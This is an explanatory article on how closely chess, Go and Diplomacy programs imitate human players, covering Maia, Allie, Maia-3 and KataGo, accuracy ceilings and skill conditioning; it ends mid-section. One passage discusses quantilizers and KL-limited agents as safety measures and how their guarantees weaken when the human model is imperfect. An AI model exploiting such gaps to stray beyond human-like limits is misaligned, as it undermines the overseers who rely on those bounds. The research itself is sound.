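# How faithfully game-playing AI copies human players: evidence from chess, Go and Diplomacy

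## The three games and what it means to copy a player

Human move prediction means building a program that predicts the move a human player would make in a given position, good or bad. Most game programs instead look for the move most likely to win. Research on human move prediction has concentrated on chess, Go and the strategy game Diplomacy. The Maia family of chess networks, the chess model Allie and a network in the Go program KataGo learned to predict the next move from records of human games. Other programs, including the Diplomacy agents Diplodocus and Cicero, start from such a predictor and search for moves that lead to better results, with a penalty for straying far from what people do.

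*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020), the paper that introduced Maia, explains why chess is well suited to studying how to copy human players. Programs have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, so a lack of playing strength will not stop a program from copying a human. Online platforms store the positions players faced, the moves they made and the time they spent. Players range from complete beginners to the world champion, and each has a rating. Go has nearly the same advantages. Diplomacy has fewer records and rougher ratings, but a player can hardly win without other players' help, so human habits matter in a way they do not in chess or Go.

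### The rules and the records

Chess and Go are two-player games in which the players take turns and can both see the whole board, which game theorists call perfect information. Go players place black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Imitating a player is simple to set up in both games because each position has one player to move, a finite list of legal moves, and one recorded move.

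The chess data come mostly from Lichess, a free online platform where people had played over a billion games by 2020. Each player has a fixed amount of time for all their moves and loses if it runs out. Blitz games allow each player 3 to 8 minutes, and bullet games allow one minute. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games because players at that speed often care more about the clock than about good moves. Test sets usually also drop the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player), since many players are reciting memorized openings. They usually drop moves made with under 30 seconds left as well. Published scores for chess therefore mostly measure play after the opening and without severe time pressure. Most Lichess games come from the middle of the skill range, so when Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a model called Maia-3 on blitz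 games from January 2023 to July 2025, they re-sampled the games to make every skill level count equally.

Every Lichess player has a separate rating for each time format. The system behind it, Glicko-2, descends from the Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Elo ties the gap between two ratings to a prediction. A player rated A who meets a player rated B should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

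where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5, a player 200 points ahead about 0.76, and a player 400 points ahead about 0.91. After each game the ratings shift, and they shift further when the result was a surprise. The numbers only have meaning inside one pool of players, so a 1500 on Lichess is not a 1500 somewhere else. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the Lichess mean was 1525, with 5% of people below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

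*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used GoGoD, a collection of professional Go games, with about 73,000 games from 1900 through 2014 for training and 6,500 from 2015 and 2016 for testing. Amateurs play on online servers that assign ranks, the Go equivalent of ratings. KataGo's human-imitation network takes the player's strength and the era of the game as inputs, according to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modeling strong and individual players. The era matters because professional playing styles have changed a good deal over a century.

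In Diplomacy, seven players, each in charge of a European power at the start of the twentieth century, compete for 34 supply centers on a map of 75 provinces. A player who gets 18 centers wins. Everyone starts with three or four centers and the same number of units. On a movement turn, a player orders each unit to hold its ground, move to a neighboring province, support another unit's hold or move, or (for a fleet) carry an army across water. All seven write their orders in secret and reveal them together. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts the average at 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million possible combinations (26 to the fifth power), compared with a few dozen legal moves in a typical chess position. An "action" in Diplomacy means one such combination.

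In Diplomacy, a unit may support any player's units, and attacks need support to succeed. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Diplodocus, describes cooperation as almost essential to victory even though only one player can win. In the ordinary game, players negotiate between turns and may lie. In the no-press version, they can communicate only through their orders. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy toward Switzerland. These meanings come from the habits of human players, not the rules, so a program trained without human games has no reason to share them.

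About 60% of the games that Paquette and colleagues gathered were draws. In a draw, a widely used rule scores each player by the square of their center count, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Someone who holds 10 centers while three rivals hold 8 each gets 100/292, or about 34%. Seven equally strong players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

The main collection of Diplomacy records, assembled by Paquette and colleagues, has 156,468 anonymized games. Only 33,279 of them are no-press games, and the records of the 105,266 games with private negotiation do not include the messages. A player's results also depend on which power they get: Turkey won 7.2% of games and Italy 3.6%. Jacob and colleagues had to compute their own approximate Elo ratings to sort players by strength.

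### How a network learns to imitate

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each legal action in each situation. As an invented example, suppose White's bishop has just captured a knight on c6. Of every 100 players rated about 1500 who reach this position, 60 recapture with the d-pawn, 30 recapture with the b-pawn, and 10 overlook the capture, play something else and stay a piece behind. As a group, these players have a policy that, in this position, gives 0.6 to the d-pawn recapture, 0.3 to the b-pawn recapture and a total of 0.1 to all other moves.

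An imitation policy is a network that learns such probabilities from game records, a method that also goes by the name of behavioral cloning. The records never contain the probabilities themselves, only single choices. For each recorded position the network outputs a probability for every legal move, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss

loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₙ | sₙ)

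where N is the number of recorded moves and π(aₙ | sₙ) is the probability the network gave, in the nth position, to the move the human actually made. With natural logarithms, a human move that had probability 0.6 adds 0.51 to the sum, a move that had 0.1 adds 2.30, and a move the network had ruled out completely would add infinity. Overconfidence is therefore expensive.

In the c6 position the lowest possible average loss is 0.90, and only a policy of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reaches it. A policy of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 pays 1.00. The difference, about 0.10, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the players and the network, which for any two policies p and q is

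KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

summed over the actions a. The unit is the nat, and the value is zero when p and q are identical. The order of the two policies matters a great deal. Take a program that recaptures with the d-pawn 60% of the time, with the b-pawn 40%, and never misses the capture. KL(players ‖ program) is infinite, because players sometimes do what the program never does. KL(program ‖ players) is only 0.12, because everything the program does is something players do at a similar rate. Cross-entropy training pushes down KL(players ‖ program) and gives no direct control over the reverse.

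### Five things "faithful" can mean

A program that copies 1500-rated players could be faithful to them in any of these ways:

1. The same most likely move: its top choice on c6 is the d-pawn recapture, as it is for most of the players.
2. The same spread of moves: it takes with the d-pawn 60 times in 100 and with the b-pawn 30 times, and the other 10 times it loses the piece.
3. The same skill: it overlooks the capture about as often as 1500-rated players do, less often than beginners and more often than masters.
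4. The same person: it takes with the b-pawn, because the one player it is a copy of always does.
5. The same results: over whole games against the same opponents, it wins, draws and loses as often as the players do.

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of test positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. It doesn't measure how well the model spreads probability across the possible moves. In the c6 position, a program that always recaptures with the d-pawn scores 60%, and so does a perfect copy of the players. No program that must name one move can do better. Monroe and colleagues report 57.1% for Maia-3, and the remaining 42.9% likewise reflects disagreement among the players as well as the model's errors. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on steering chess policies with language, defines expected accuracy as the average probability given to the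 human's move. In this example, expected accuracy ranks the perfect copy below the one-move program, which gets 60% while the perfect copy gets 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. Cross-entropy ranks the two correctly, since the one-move program's loss is infinite.

An engine can match a person's playing strength without choosing the same moves. For years, the standard way to make a chess engine beatable has been to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, on positions from players of different ratings. The strongest versions predicted the players' moves better than the weaker ones at almost every level, including for players they would easily beat, so limiting the search did not make Stockfish play more like a weak human.

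A program can also predict a group's moves well without matching its skill. The program that always recaptures with the d-pawn picks the players' most common move and never loses the piece, so it plays this position better than the group it imitates. Individual players' mistakes average out, which Jacob and colleagues offer as the reason the weakest Maia models appear to outperform the people they learned from when set to favor their most likely moves. A designer who wants to match the players' skill therefore has to aim for that separately. Maia-2, for instance, receives each player's rating category, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the model's inner workings, describes its objective as matching play at that level, mistakes included.

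A copy can match the spread of moves at a rating level perfectly without playing like any one person at that level. The 60 and the 30 could come from one group of players who always use the d-pawn and another who always use the b-pawn, in which case no one player would mix the two as the copy does. *Matilda* distinguishes models of the population at a skill level, such as Maia and KataGo's human network, from models of how an individual deviates from that population. The deviations are large enough to detect, and Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that reliably identified individual chess players from just a few of their games.

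Copying a player can also mean producing whole games like theirs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the usual objective of imitation, which is to act like the demonstrator, from its purpose, which is for events to unfold similarly. Small differences in how a program acts can add up over a game. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that the divergence over a whole sequence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A program that diverged from human players by 0.10 nats at each of 40 moves would diverge by 4 nats over the game. Starting from even odds, an observer who knew both policies could then reach odds of about 55 to 1, on a typical human game, that a human had played it. A matching rating would not show that a program plays like a person either. A program that drew every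 game against 1500-rated opponents would score exactly 50% and earn a rating of 1500, with a record that no 1500-rated person has.

These distances matter for AI safety partly because of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to a program that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of actions drawn from a trusted base distribution, which, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests, might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. With q at 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base. This follows from the bound in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), under which a quantilizer takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's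 probability under the base. A disastrous act that one person in 10,000 would commit comes up at most once in 1,000. But nobody knows D for human beings. Carey points out that in practice one has only samples from it, and a model of human behavior, which is one candidate for the base, has to be estimated from such samples. If the model gives 1% to something no person would do, the limit on that action becomes 10% instead of zero, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how closely the model matches real people. Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that maximize reward under a limit on their KL divergence from an imitator. The agent and the people can both be close to the imitator while KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite. In unfamiliar situations, a well-calibrated imitator has to leave some probability on acts the people would never commit, because the records do not rule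 them out.

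## How often imitators play the same move as the human

Move-matching accuracy measures how often a model's most probable move is the one the human played, in games that the model did not train on. It doesn't take into account how confident the model was. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, tested a chess model whose top choice matched the human's move 55.23% of the time, while the human's move was among its five most probable moves 90.95% of the time. In about four misses out of five, the human had played the model's second, third, fourth or fifth choice. Move-matching accuracy counts those misses the same as ones where the human played a move the model thought very unlikely.

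### What the test leaves out

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set the pattern for chess tests with Maia. They made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each containing 10,000 games played only between players in that band. After they made the usual exclusions of the first ten plies and moves made with under 30 seconds left, about 500,000 positions per band remained.

The 30-second rule removes a lot of fast chess. In a three-minute game, it covers the last sixth of each player's time. The test set that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built for their model Allie in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* leaves out even more. According to Monroe and colleagues, it excludes the rest of the game once either player falls below 30 seconds. Many games reach that point. *UniMaia* reports that 34% of games in a batch of 3.8 million from Lichess in January 2023 ended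 because a player ran out of time. The published scores would probably be lower if these time scrambles were included.

The opening rule leaves out moves that Otter found harder to predict than later ones, even though players memorize their openings. Kumar S kept the openings in, and Otter matched 52.09% of moves in the first ten plies, 55.84% in the middlegame (plies 30 to 79) and 62.46% from ply 80 on. Players memorize different openings, and in the first few moves a model has almost no information about which one a player prefers. Leaving out the first ten plies would raise Otter's overall score from 55.2% to about 55.8%. Both rules therefore probably raise the models' scores a little.

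### From Maia to Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first measured how well existing engines predict human moves. Stockfish, at search depths from 1 to 15, matched 33% to 41% of them. They also tested eight versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned from self-play, taken from different stages of its training. The weakest versions matched about a quarter of human moves, and the strongest matched 46%. Neither engine was built to imitate people, but they match this many moves because people often find the good move, especially when there is only one. Every model they tested matched human moves more often in positions where the best move was far better than the second best. In many of those positions the best move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

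Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but its designers trained it on human games. It consists of nine networks, one for each rating band, each trained on 12 million games. The networks are small by current standards, with six blocks of convolutional layers (layers that combine information from neighboring squares). The designers tried a much larger network, but it brought only a small gain and required far more computation. To predict a move, Maia picks the one with the highest probability, without looking ahead. Adding even ten steps of ordinary tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although later researchers found gentler forms of search that raise it slightly.

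Maia predicted human moves with an accuracy ranging from 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones, to 52.9%, when the same network predicted 1900-rated players. Its lowest accuracy equaled the best engine's.

Comparing Maia with later models requires a shared test. Zhang and colleagues took the blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, thinned them out so that each 100-point band had roughly the same number, and held back 18,000 games, which yielded 884,049 positions after the usual cuts. Monroe and colleagues used the same positions for Maia-3, and their comparison includes the following scores:

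| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92M | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23M | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355M | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5M | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, middle | 23M | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79M | 57.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 points. That margin may be slightly too narrow, because the positions come in runs of about 49 from the same game and so are not independent. But the gaps between most of the models are much larger than any plausible correction.

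Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input, and it scored only 0.4 points higher. Allie, which handles chess the way a language model handles text, brought a larger gain. It is a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and learns how much each should draw on the others. Allie's tokens are mainly the 1,968 moves that standard notation can express. The network receives only the moves so far and has to work out from them where the pieces are. Its top choice was legal in 100.0% of positions from human games and 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, so it does this almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained on 91 million games. Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long the player will think and who will win.

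GPT-3.5 is an odd entry in the table because OpenAI didn't build it to play chess. Zhang and colleagues gave it each game as text in standard notation and asked for the next move, substituting a random legal move in the rare cases where its answer was illegal. It beat Maia by two points. They point out that its comparison with Allie is hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 is much larger and its training text may have included far more chess.

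GPT-3.5 and Allie also had the earlier moves of each game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that giving Maia the previous twelve plies added about 3 points, but Monroe and colleagues list the version of Maia compared here as having no history. Some of the gap between Maia and the later models may therefore come from this extra input rather than better learning.

### How Maia-3 works, and what size buys

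Maia-3 is also a transformer, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each token records the piece on its square now and in the seven previous positions, along with both players' ratings. Eight layers of attention update each token with information from the others. A final step compares every starting square with every destination square to produce a 64 by 64 grid of scores, and the network turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities.

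The network's most unusual feature is how it represents distance. In a sentence, words that are close together usually matter most to each other, and standard transformers have that built in. On a chessboard, a rook on c1 has more to do with c8 than with b2, unless a pawn blocks the file. Monroe and colleagues added a component called Geometric Attention Bias, which uses the whole position to compute, for every pair of squares, how much extra weight one should give the other. In one illustration, ordinary attention from a white rook on c1 highlights the important pieces, the geometric part highlights the squares a rook's move away, and the two combined highlight a pinned black knight on c5. The 5-million-parameter version with this component chose the human's move 55.4% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the better of two standard alternatives. A 3-million-parameter network with the component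 did as well as larger networks without it.

So design affected accuracy more than size did. The smallest Maia-3 came within 0.3 points of Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. Within the Maia-3 family, growing from 5 to 23 million parameters added 1.2 points, a little over half a point per doubling, and growing from 23 to 79 million added 0.5, a little under 0.3 per doubling. Allie's gains shrank too. Its 124-million-parameter version scored 1.2 points below the standard one, and its 774-million-parameter version scored only 0.3 above it. Even if Maia-3 kept gaining 0.3 points per doubling, a network a thousand times larger would reach about 60%, and the gains have been shrinking. More games might help more than more parameters. Allie's accuracy fell by a full point when Zhang and colleagues trained it on half the games, but they had already used a year of Lichess blitz and doubted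 that anyone could assemble a dataset ten times as large.

These averages combine weak and strong players, for whom the results differ. Monroe and colleagues found that larger networks improved predictions of strong players several times as much as predictions of weak ones. For very strong players, Maia-3 gains up to 5 points over earlier models without search. Its overall gain over the best earlier model, Allie with search, is only 1.2 points.

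### Scores from other tests

UniMaia does not overtake Maia-3. It combines a strong, frozen Leela network with a second network trained to adjust Leela's output according to a prompt in ordinary English, which might describe the players' ratings and the opening. On the Allie benchmark, the frozen network alone matched 41.3% of human moves and the complete system matched 55.5%. Allie itself matched 56.4%, and it is well behind Maia-3 in Monroe and colleagues' figures. UniMaia came first on the two tests where a prompt describes the players and the game in general terms, but on the two tests of following a named opening it lost clearly to ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess games and chess writing.

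Allie scored 55.7% on this benchmark in its designers' own test and 56.4% in *UniMaia*. Between the same two tests, Maia fell from 51.6% to 50.4% and GPT-3.5 rose from 53.7% to 55.0%. The scores probably differ because the main figures in *UniMaia* include the first ten plies, since *UniMaia* treats results without them as an additional set. Two runs of nominally the same benchmark can differ by more than a point in either direction, so a half-point lead means little unless both models were tested in the same run.

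Otter's 55.23% is harder still to place. It looks slightly lower than Allie's score and almost two points lower than Maia-3's, but the tests have little in common:

- Kumar S used rapid games, in which each player has about 8 to 15 minutes, from February 2025. The Allie set consists of blitz games from 2022.
- Otter's test includes the openings, and Kumar S does not mention removing moves made with little time left. Otter also receives the clock as an input.
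- The 1.1 million positions come in equal numbers from eleven rating brackets, of which the lowest covers everyone below 1100 and the highest everyone at 2000 or above. Otter's accuracy was 49.5% in the lowest bracket and 57.4% among players rated 1900 to 1999, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many positions come from each.

Kumar S reports that Otter leads Maia-2 by two points, but took Maia-2's score of 53.25% from the paper that introduced it and did not run the model on Otter's positions. Kumar S acknowledges that the comparison does not fully control for differences in the training data. Maia-2 scores 52.0% on the Allie set in Monroe and colleagues' comparison, and a version trained on blitz scores 52.3% to 53.0% on the human-move tests in *UniMaia*, so the choice of test alone can account for a good part of a two-point lead. Otter may be an excellent model for its size (15.3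 million parameters, trained for a month on one modest graphics processor), but we cannot tell from the published figures whether it predicts people better than Allie or Maia-3.

In Go, imitation networks reached the same range years earlier. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network trained only to predict human moves. DeepMind reported that this network matched 57.0% of moves in held-out games between strong amateurs. On professional games, published scores for networks without search run from 54.7% to 57.8%. Go has up to 361 legal moves in a position, against a few dozen in chess, but no competent player would consider most of them. The players in these Go collections are also all strong, while the chess tests include near-beginners, so the similar percentages do not show that the networks copy people equally well in the two games.

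### What a score of 57% means

Suppose that 100 players reach the same position, and 50 choose move A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C. A program that always names A matches 50% of them. A perfect copy, which spreads its choices as the players do, matches

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

or 38%. The better copy gets the lower score, as it did in the c6 position. The 38% is also the rate at which two players picked at random from the group agree with each other. By this measure, then, real players would be worse than a one-move program at imitating real players.

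A model that scores 57% may match the human's move less often in a real game, because it may not always play its most probable move. When Allie without search played people on Lichess, it drew its moves at random from its predicted probabilities. The chance that a move drawn this way matches the human's is called expected accuracy. *UniMaia* reports that Allie's expected accuracy on the Allie benchmark is 44.1%, against 56.4% for always choosing its most probable move. The two measures can also rank models differently. A variant of UniMaia with extra training on information about time scored lower than the original on top moves (54.7% against 55.5%) but higher on expected accuracy (43.8% against 42.2%).

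The score would be easier to interpret if anyone knew the maximum. In the example above it is 50%. Over a whole test set it is

ceiling = average over positions of maxₐ p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the share of players who choose move a in position s. If the ceiling on the Allie set were 58%, Maia-3 would be nearly finished as a predictor of top moves. If it were 75%, Maia-3 would be missing a great deal.

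The direct way to measure how predictable human moves are is to take positions that many people have faced and count how often they made the most popular choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected such positions to predict blunders. Most chess positions occur only once, but they found 1.06 million that had come up more than ten times in their data. Almost all of these were from the beginning or end of a game. The usual tests exclude the first ten plies, so they don't score most of the positions where counting works best.

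Counting also overestimates the ceiling when few people have faced each position. Suppose players split evenly between two moves, so the true ceiling is 50%. If ten people have faced the position, one move will usually be ahead by luck, and the more popular move will have about 62% of the choices on average. Comparing pairs of players avoids this problem. The rate c at which two people in the same position choose the same move is easy to estimate without bias, and the ceiling must lie between c and √c. It can't be lower than c because c is a weighted average of the moves' shares, which can't exceed the largest share. It can't be higher than √c because the square of the largest share is one of the terms that add up to c. In the 50/30/20 example, this places the ceiling between 38% and 62%, which is correct but not very informative.

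None of the papers behind Maia, Allie and Maia-3 reports a measured upper limit on move-matching accuracy. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that weaker players are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy for them levels off at around 50% whatever the network. They think strong players are consistent but hard to model, which leaves room for better networks. Their evidence is that larger networks were clearly better at predicting strong players' moves but barely better at predicting weak players' moves. Another hint is that the Maia networks trained on 1300-rated and 1500-rated players choose the same move in 79% of positions, yet each matches only about half of human moves. This would be expected if both networks have found a typical choice from which individual players often depart. It would also happen if both networks had the same blind spots, which is quite possible because they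 have the same design.

The weakness in Monroe and colleagues' conjecture is that a larger network can only make better use of the information it has. If accuracy stops rising as the network grows, the remaining errors may come from randomness in the players or from information the model never receives. Monroe and colleagues found an example of missing information when they gave the 5-million-parameter network the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, and the gain was largest for weak players, the group for which increasing the network's size had helped least.

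The 50/30/20 position shows why this happens. Suppose that the 100 players are two groups of 50. In the first, 80% play A, 10% play B and 10% play C. In the second, 20% play A, 50% play B and 30% play C. Together they still give 50, 30 and 20. A program that can't tell the groups apart does best by always naming A, and matches 50% of the moves. A program that can tell them apart names A for the first group and B for the second, and matches 65% of the same players' moves. Extra information never lowers the ceiling and often raises it, so a model that is given the ratings has a different ceiling from one that is given only the board, and a model that also has the clock or the player's past games has a higher one still.

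The ceiling for the strongest players is even less clear. If stronger players are more consistent, it should rise steadily with rating. Maia-3's accuracy rises over most of the range but drops for games rated above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the ceiling itself falls there or their network just predicts these games poorly. Otter's accuracy also dips at the top, from 57.4% for players rated 1900 to 1999 to 56.8% for those rated 2000 or above. Kumar S attributes this to the mix of players in the highest bracket, which ranges from club players to titled players with very different opening preparation.

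## Copying players of a given strength

Players rated 1100 and 1900 often choose different moves in the same position, so no single prediction suits both. Skill conditioning gives a model the player's rating or rank so that it predicts players of that strength. It works if the model predicts players best when set to their own rating or rank, and if raising the setting changes its predictions the way people's play changes as they improve, with good moves gradually becoming more likely.

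### A separate network for each rating

Maia copies players of a given strength with nine networks, each trained on games from one rating band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested every network on all nine bands. Each network's accuracy at predicting human moves peaked near the band it was trained on and fell smoothly on both sides.

Every version of Stockfish, even those with the shallowest search, predicted human moves more accurately as the players got stronger. Weak versions of Leela were most accurate on the weakest players and became less accurate as ratings rose, while the strongest version became more accurate. One Leela version of intermediate strength matched about 40% of moves at every rating. The table gives the rating band that each model predicted best.

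| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, middle version | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

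Most of the Maia networks are most accurate on players a band or two above those they were trained on, probably because stronger players are easier to predict. This makes a network's peak a slightly unreliable test of which strength it copies best. It is more useful to compare different networks on the same players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) did this with three of the networks. On players rated below 1600, Maia 1100 matched 51.5% of moves and Maia 1900 matched 48.5%. On players rated 2000 and above, Maia 1900 matched 53.2% and Maia 1100 only 45.9%. Between 1600 and 2000, Maia 1500 was best, though it beat Maia 1900 by just 0.3 points. Using a network trained on players of a very different strength can therefore lower accuracy by about seven points, but a small mismatch makes little difference.

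### Why nine networks can contradict each other

Training the networks separately causes a problem that does not show up in accuracy scores. Tang and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle, rated 1500 for difficulty, in which one move gives immediate checkmate. Players below that level should tend to miss the mate and players above it should tend to see it, but Maia 1100 chose the mating move and Maia 1700 did not.

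Each network learned from different games, and nothing in training makes neighboring networks err in the same direction. Suppose the share of players who find the best move in a position rises by 3 points from each band to the next, and each network's estimate of that share is off by about 3 points, up or down at random. The estimate then rises between any two neighboring networks about three times in four, but it rises at all eight steps in fewer than 12% of such positions. Nine fairly accurate networks can therefore easily give a confused picture of how people improve, which is a serious flaw if the purpose is to show a student what slightly stronger players do.

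### Maia-2: one network for every rating

Maia-2's single network works in four steps.

1. A stack of convolutional layers turns the current board into a set of feature maps, which are 8 by 8 grids of numbers that each pick out some learned pattern. The players' ratings play no part in this step.
2. The network looks up two vectors of 128 numbers, one for the rating band of the player to move and one for the opponent's band. There are eleven bands, and training sets the numbers for each.
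3. Two attention layers combine the feature maps with the ratings. In attention, each item has a query, a key and a value, and the match between one item's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value flows into it. The items here are feature maps, and the ratings enter through the queries:

   Q\* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W

   where Q is the ordinary query, e_a and e_o are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a learned matrix. Changing a rating therefore changes how much weight each feature map receives.
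4. The result feeds several outputs, including a probability for every move and a prediction of who will win.

Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention. Play does not change in proportion to rating, so they gave each rating band its own vector instead of using the rating itself. This lets the network treat each band differently, but the rest of the network is the same for neighboring bands, so it makes mostly the same errors for both.

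The opponent's rating was a new input. Each Maia network had learned only from games between players in the same rating band, but people may well play differently against someone much stronger. Mismatched games are rare on Lichess, so Tang and colleagues went through 5.1 billion games in chunks of 20,000 and took at most 20 games per pairing of bands from each chunk. That left 169 million games, all at rapid time controls.

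Combining the networks improves accuracy by less than the headline figure suggests. Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 beats every other model by almost two points, averaged over three groups of players, but the runner-up is Maia 1500 applied to all three groups. Using the best of the three Maia networks for each group gives an average of 52.4%, against 53.3% for Maia-2, and their comparison leaves out Maia 1700, which should suit the middle group best. The attention layers do improve accuracy. When Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on the games available to Maia, it scored 52.7%, and a version that simply attached the rating vectors to the encoded board scored 51.8%.

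### Measuring coherence

Tang and colleagues' main claim about Maia-2 is that its predictions at different ratings are consistent with one another, which they call coherence. They measured coherence in two ways on 100,000 positions, using Stockfish's evaluations to identify the best move.

- A model treats a position monotonically if the probability it gives to the best move rises at every step up in rating. Maia did this in about 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%.
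- A model treats a position transitionally if its top choice is a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Maia did this in about 17% of positions and Maia-2 in 22%.

In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move becomes its top choice at 1500.

Both percentages are hard to judge without knowing what real players do. A position fails the monotonic test if there is even one tiny dip among the ratings, so a perfect copy of human play would fail wherever players of middling strength are the most likely to fall for a trap. A perfect copy would also score below 100% on the transitional test, because positions in which everyone finds the best move, or nobody does, don't count as transitional. Tang and colleagues had no human figure to compare with the 27%. The result shows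 that Maia-2's curves are much smoother than Maia's, but not that they match those of real players.

Other measurements suggest that the ratings have sensible effects. As the rating setting rises, Maia-2's predicted moves improve at every step by Stockfish's evaluation. Changing the rating of the player to move alters Maia-2's top choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating alters it in at most 6%. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 disagree in 35% of positions in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests. The two sets of tests did not use the same positions, but some of the extra disagreement is probably noise from training the models separately.

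Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple regressions that estimate a fact about the position from a network's internal numbers. After the attention layers, the probes estimated Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more accurately at higher rating settings, but they detected whether the player to move had two bishops about equally well at every setting. This fits how people differ, because a beginner can count bishops but often can't tell who is winning.

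In games between players of different strengths, Maia-2 predicted moves better than Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 for nearly every pairing. Its advantage could come from the opponent's rating, the player's own rating or the better network. Tang and colleagues tested Maia-2 without its attention module and without some of its training targets, but not without the opponent's rating, so it is unclear how much that input helps.

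### Maia-3: a blend of two vectors

Maia-3 drops the bands. Monroe and colleagues took over a method from Allie in which the network learns only two rating vectors, a "weak" one that stands for a rating of 0 and a "strong" one that stands for 5000, far above any human. The vector for a player rated k is a mixture of the two:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A 1500-rated player gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one, and a 1600-rated player gets 68% and 32%.

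Every rating's vector thus lies on a straight line between two points, so neighboring ratings have nearly identical inputs. The later layers can still respond to the rating in complicated ways, so predictions need not change monotonically with rating. Unlike rating bands, this method lets what the network learns about 1500-rated players also affect its predictions for players at 1550 and 1650, with no jump at a boundary. Monroe and colleagues note that using the rating as a plain number would be just as expressive, but they kept the vectors because the same slot could later hold other information, such as an individual player's style.

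The same rating setting does not represent the same players in every Maia model. Maia learned from a mix of formats, Maia-2 from rapid games and Maia-3 from blitz. According to Tang and colleagues, a player rated 1800 in rapid on Lichess is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz.

### KataGo's human network

Amateur Go ranks rise through the kyu grades, where a smaller number is stronger, and then through the dan grades from 1 to 9. KataGo's human-imitation network dates from July 2024, according to *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's website. KataGo normally loads it alongside its regular, superhuman network. The example settings in the KataGo release notes imitate a 5-kyu player, but users can choose other ranks. *KataGo v1.15.x*, an announcement on the Online Go forum, reports that the network can also imitate professional play from a chosen year, as far back as 1800.

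*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) lists the network's inputs as the position, the ranks of both players and the date of the game. The date matters for amateurs too, because many of them took up new openings after the self-play program AlphaZero made them popular. Amateurs of the same rank therefore tended to open differently before and after the change. Without the date, the network's openings would be a mixture that fits neither period.

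### Estimating a player's rank from imitation policies

The *Extra Networks* page suggests that developers could use the network to estimate players' ranks. Kuboki and colleagues did so, and their results also indirectly test skill conditioning. If the policies for different ranks differ as real players of those ranks do, the probabilities those policies give to a person's moves should indicate how strong that person is.

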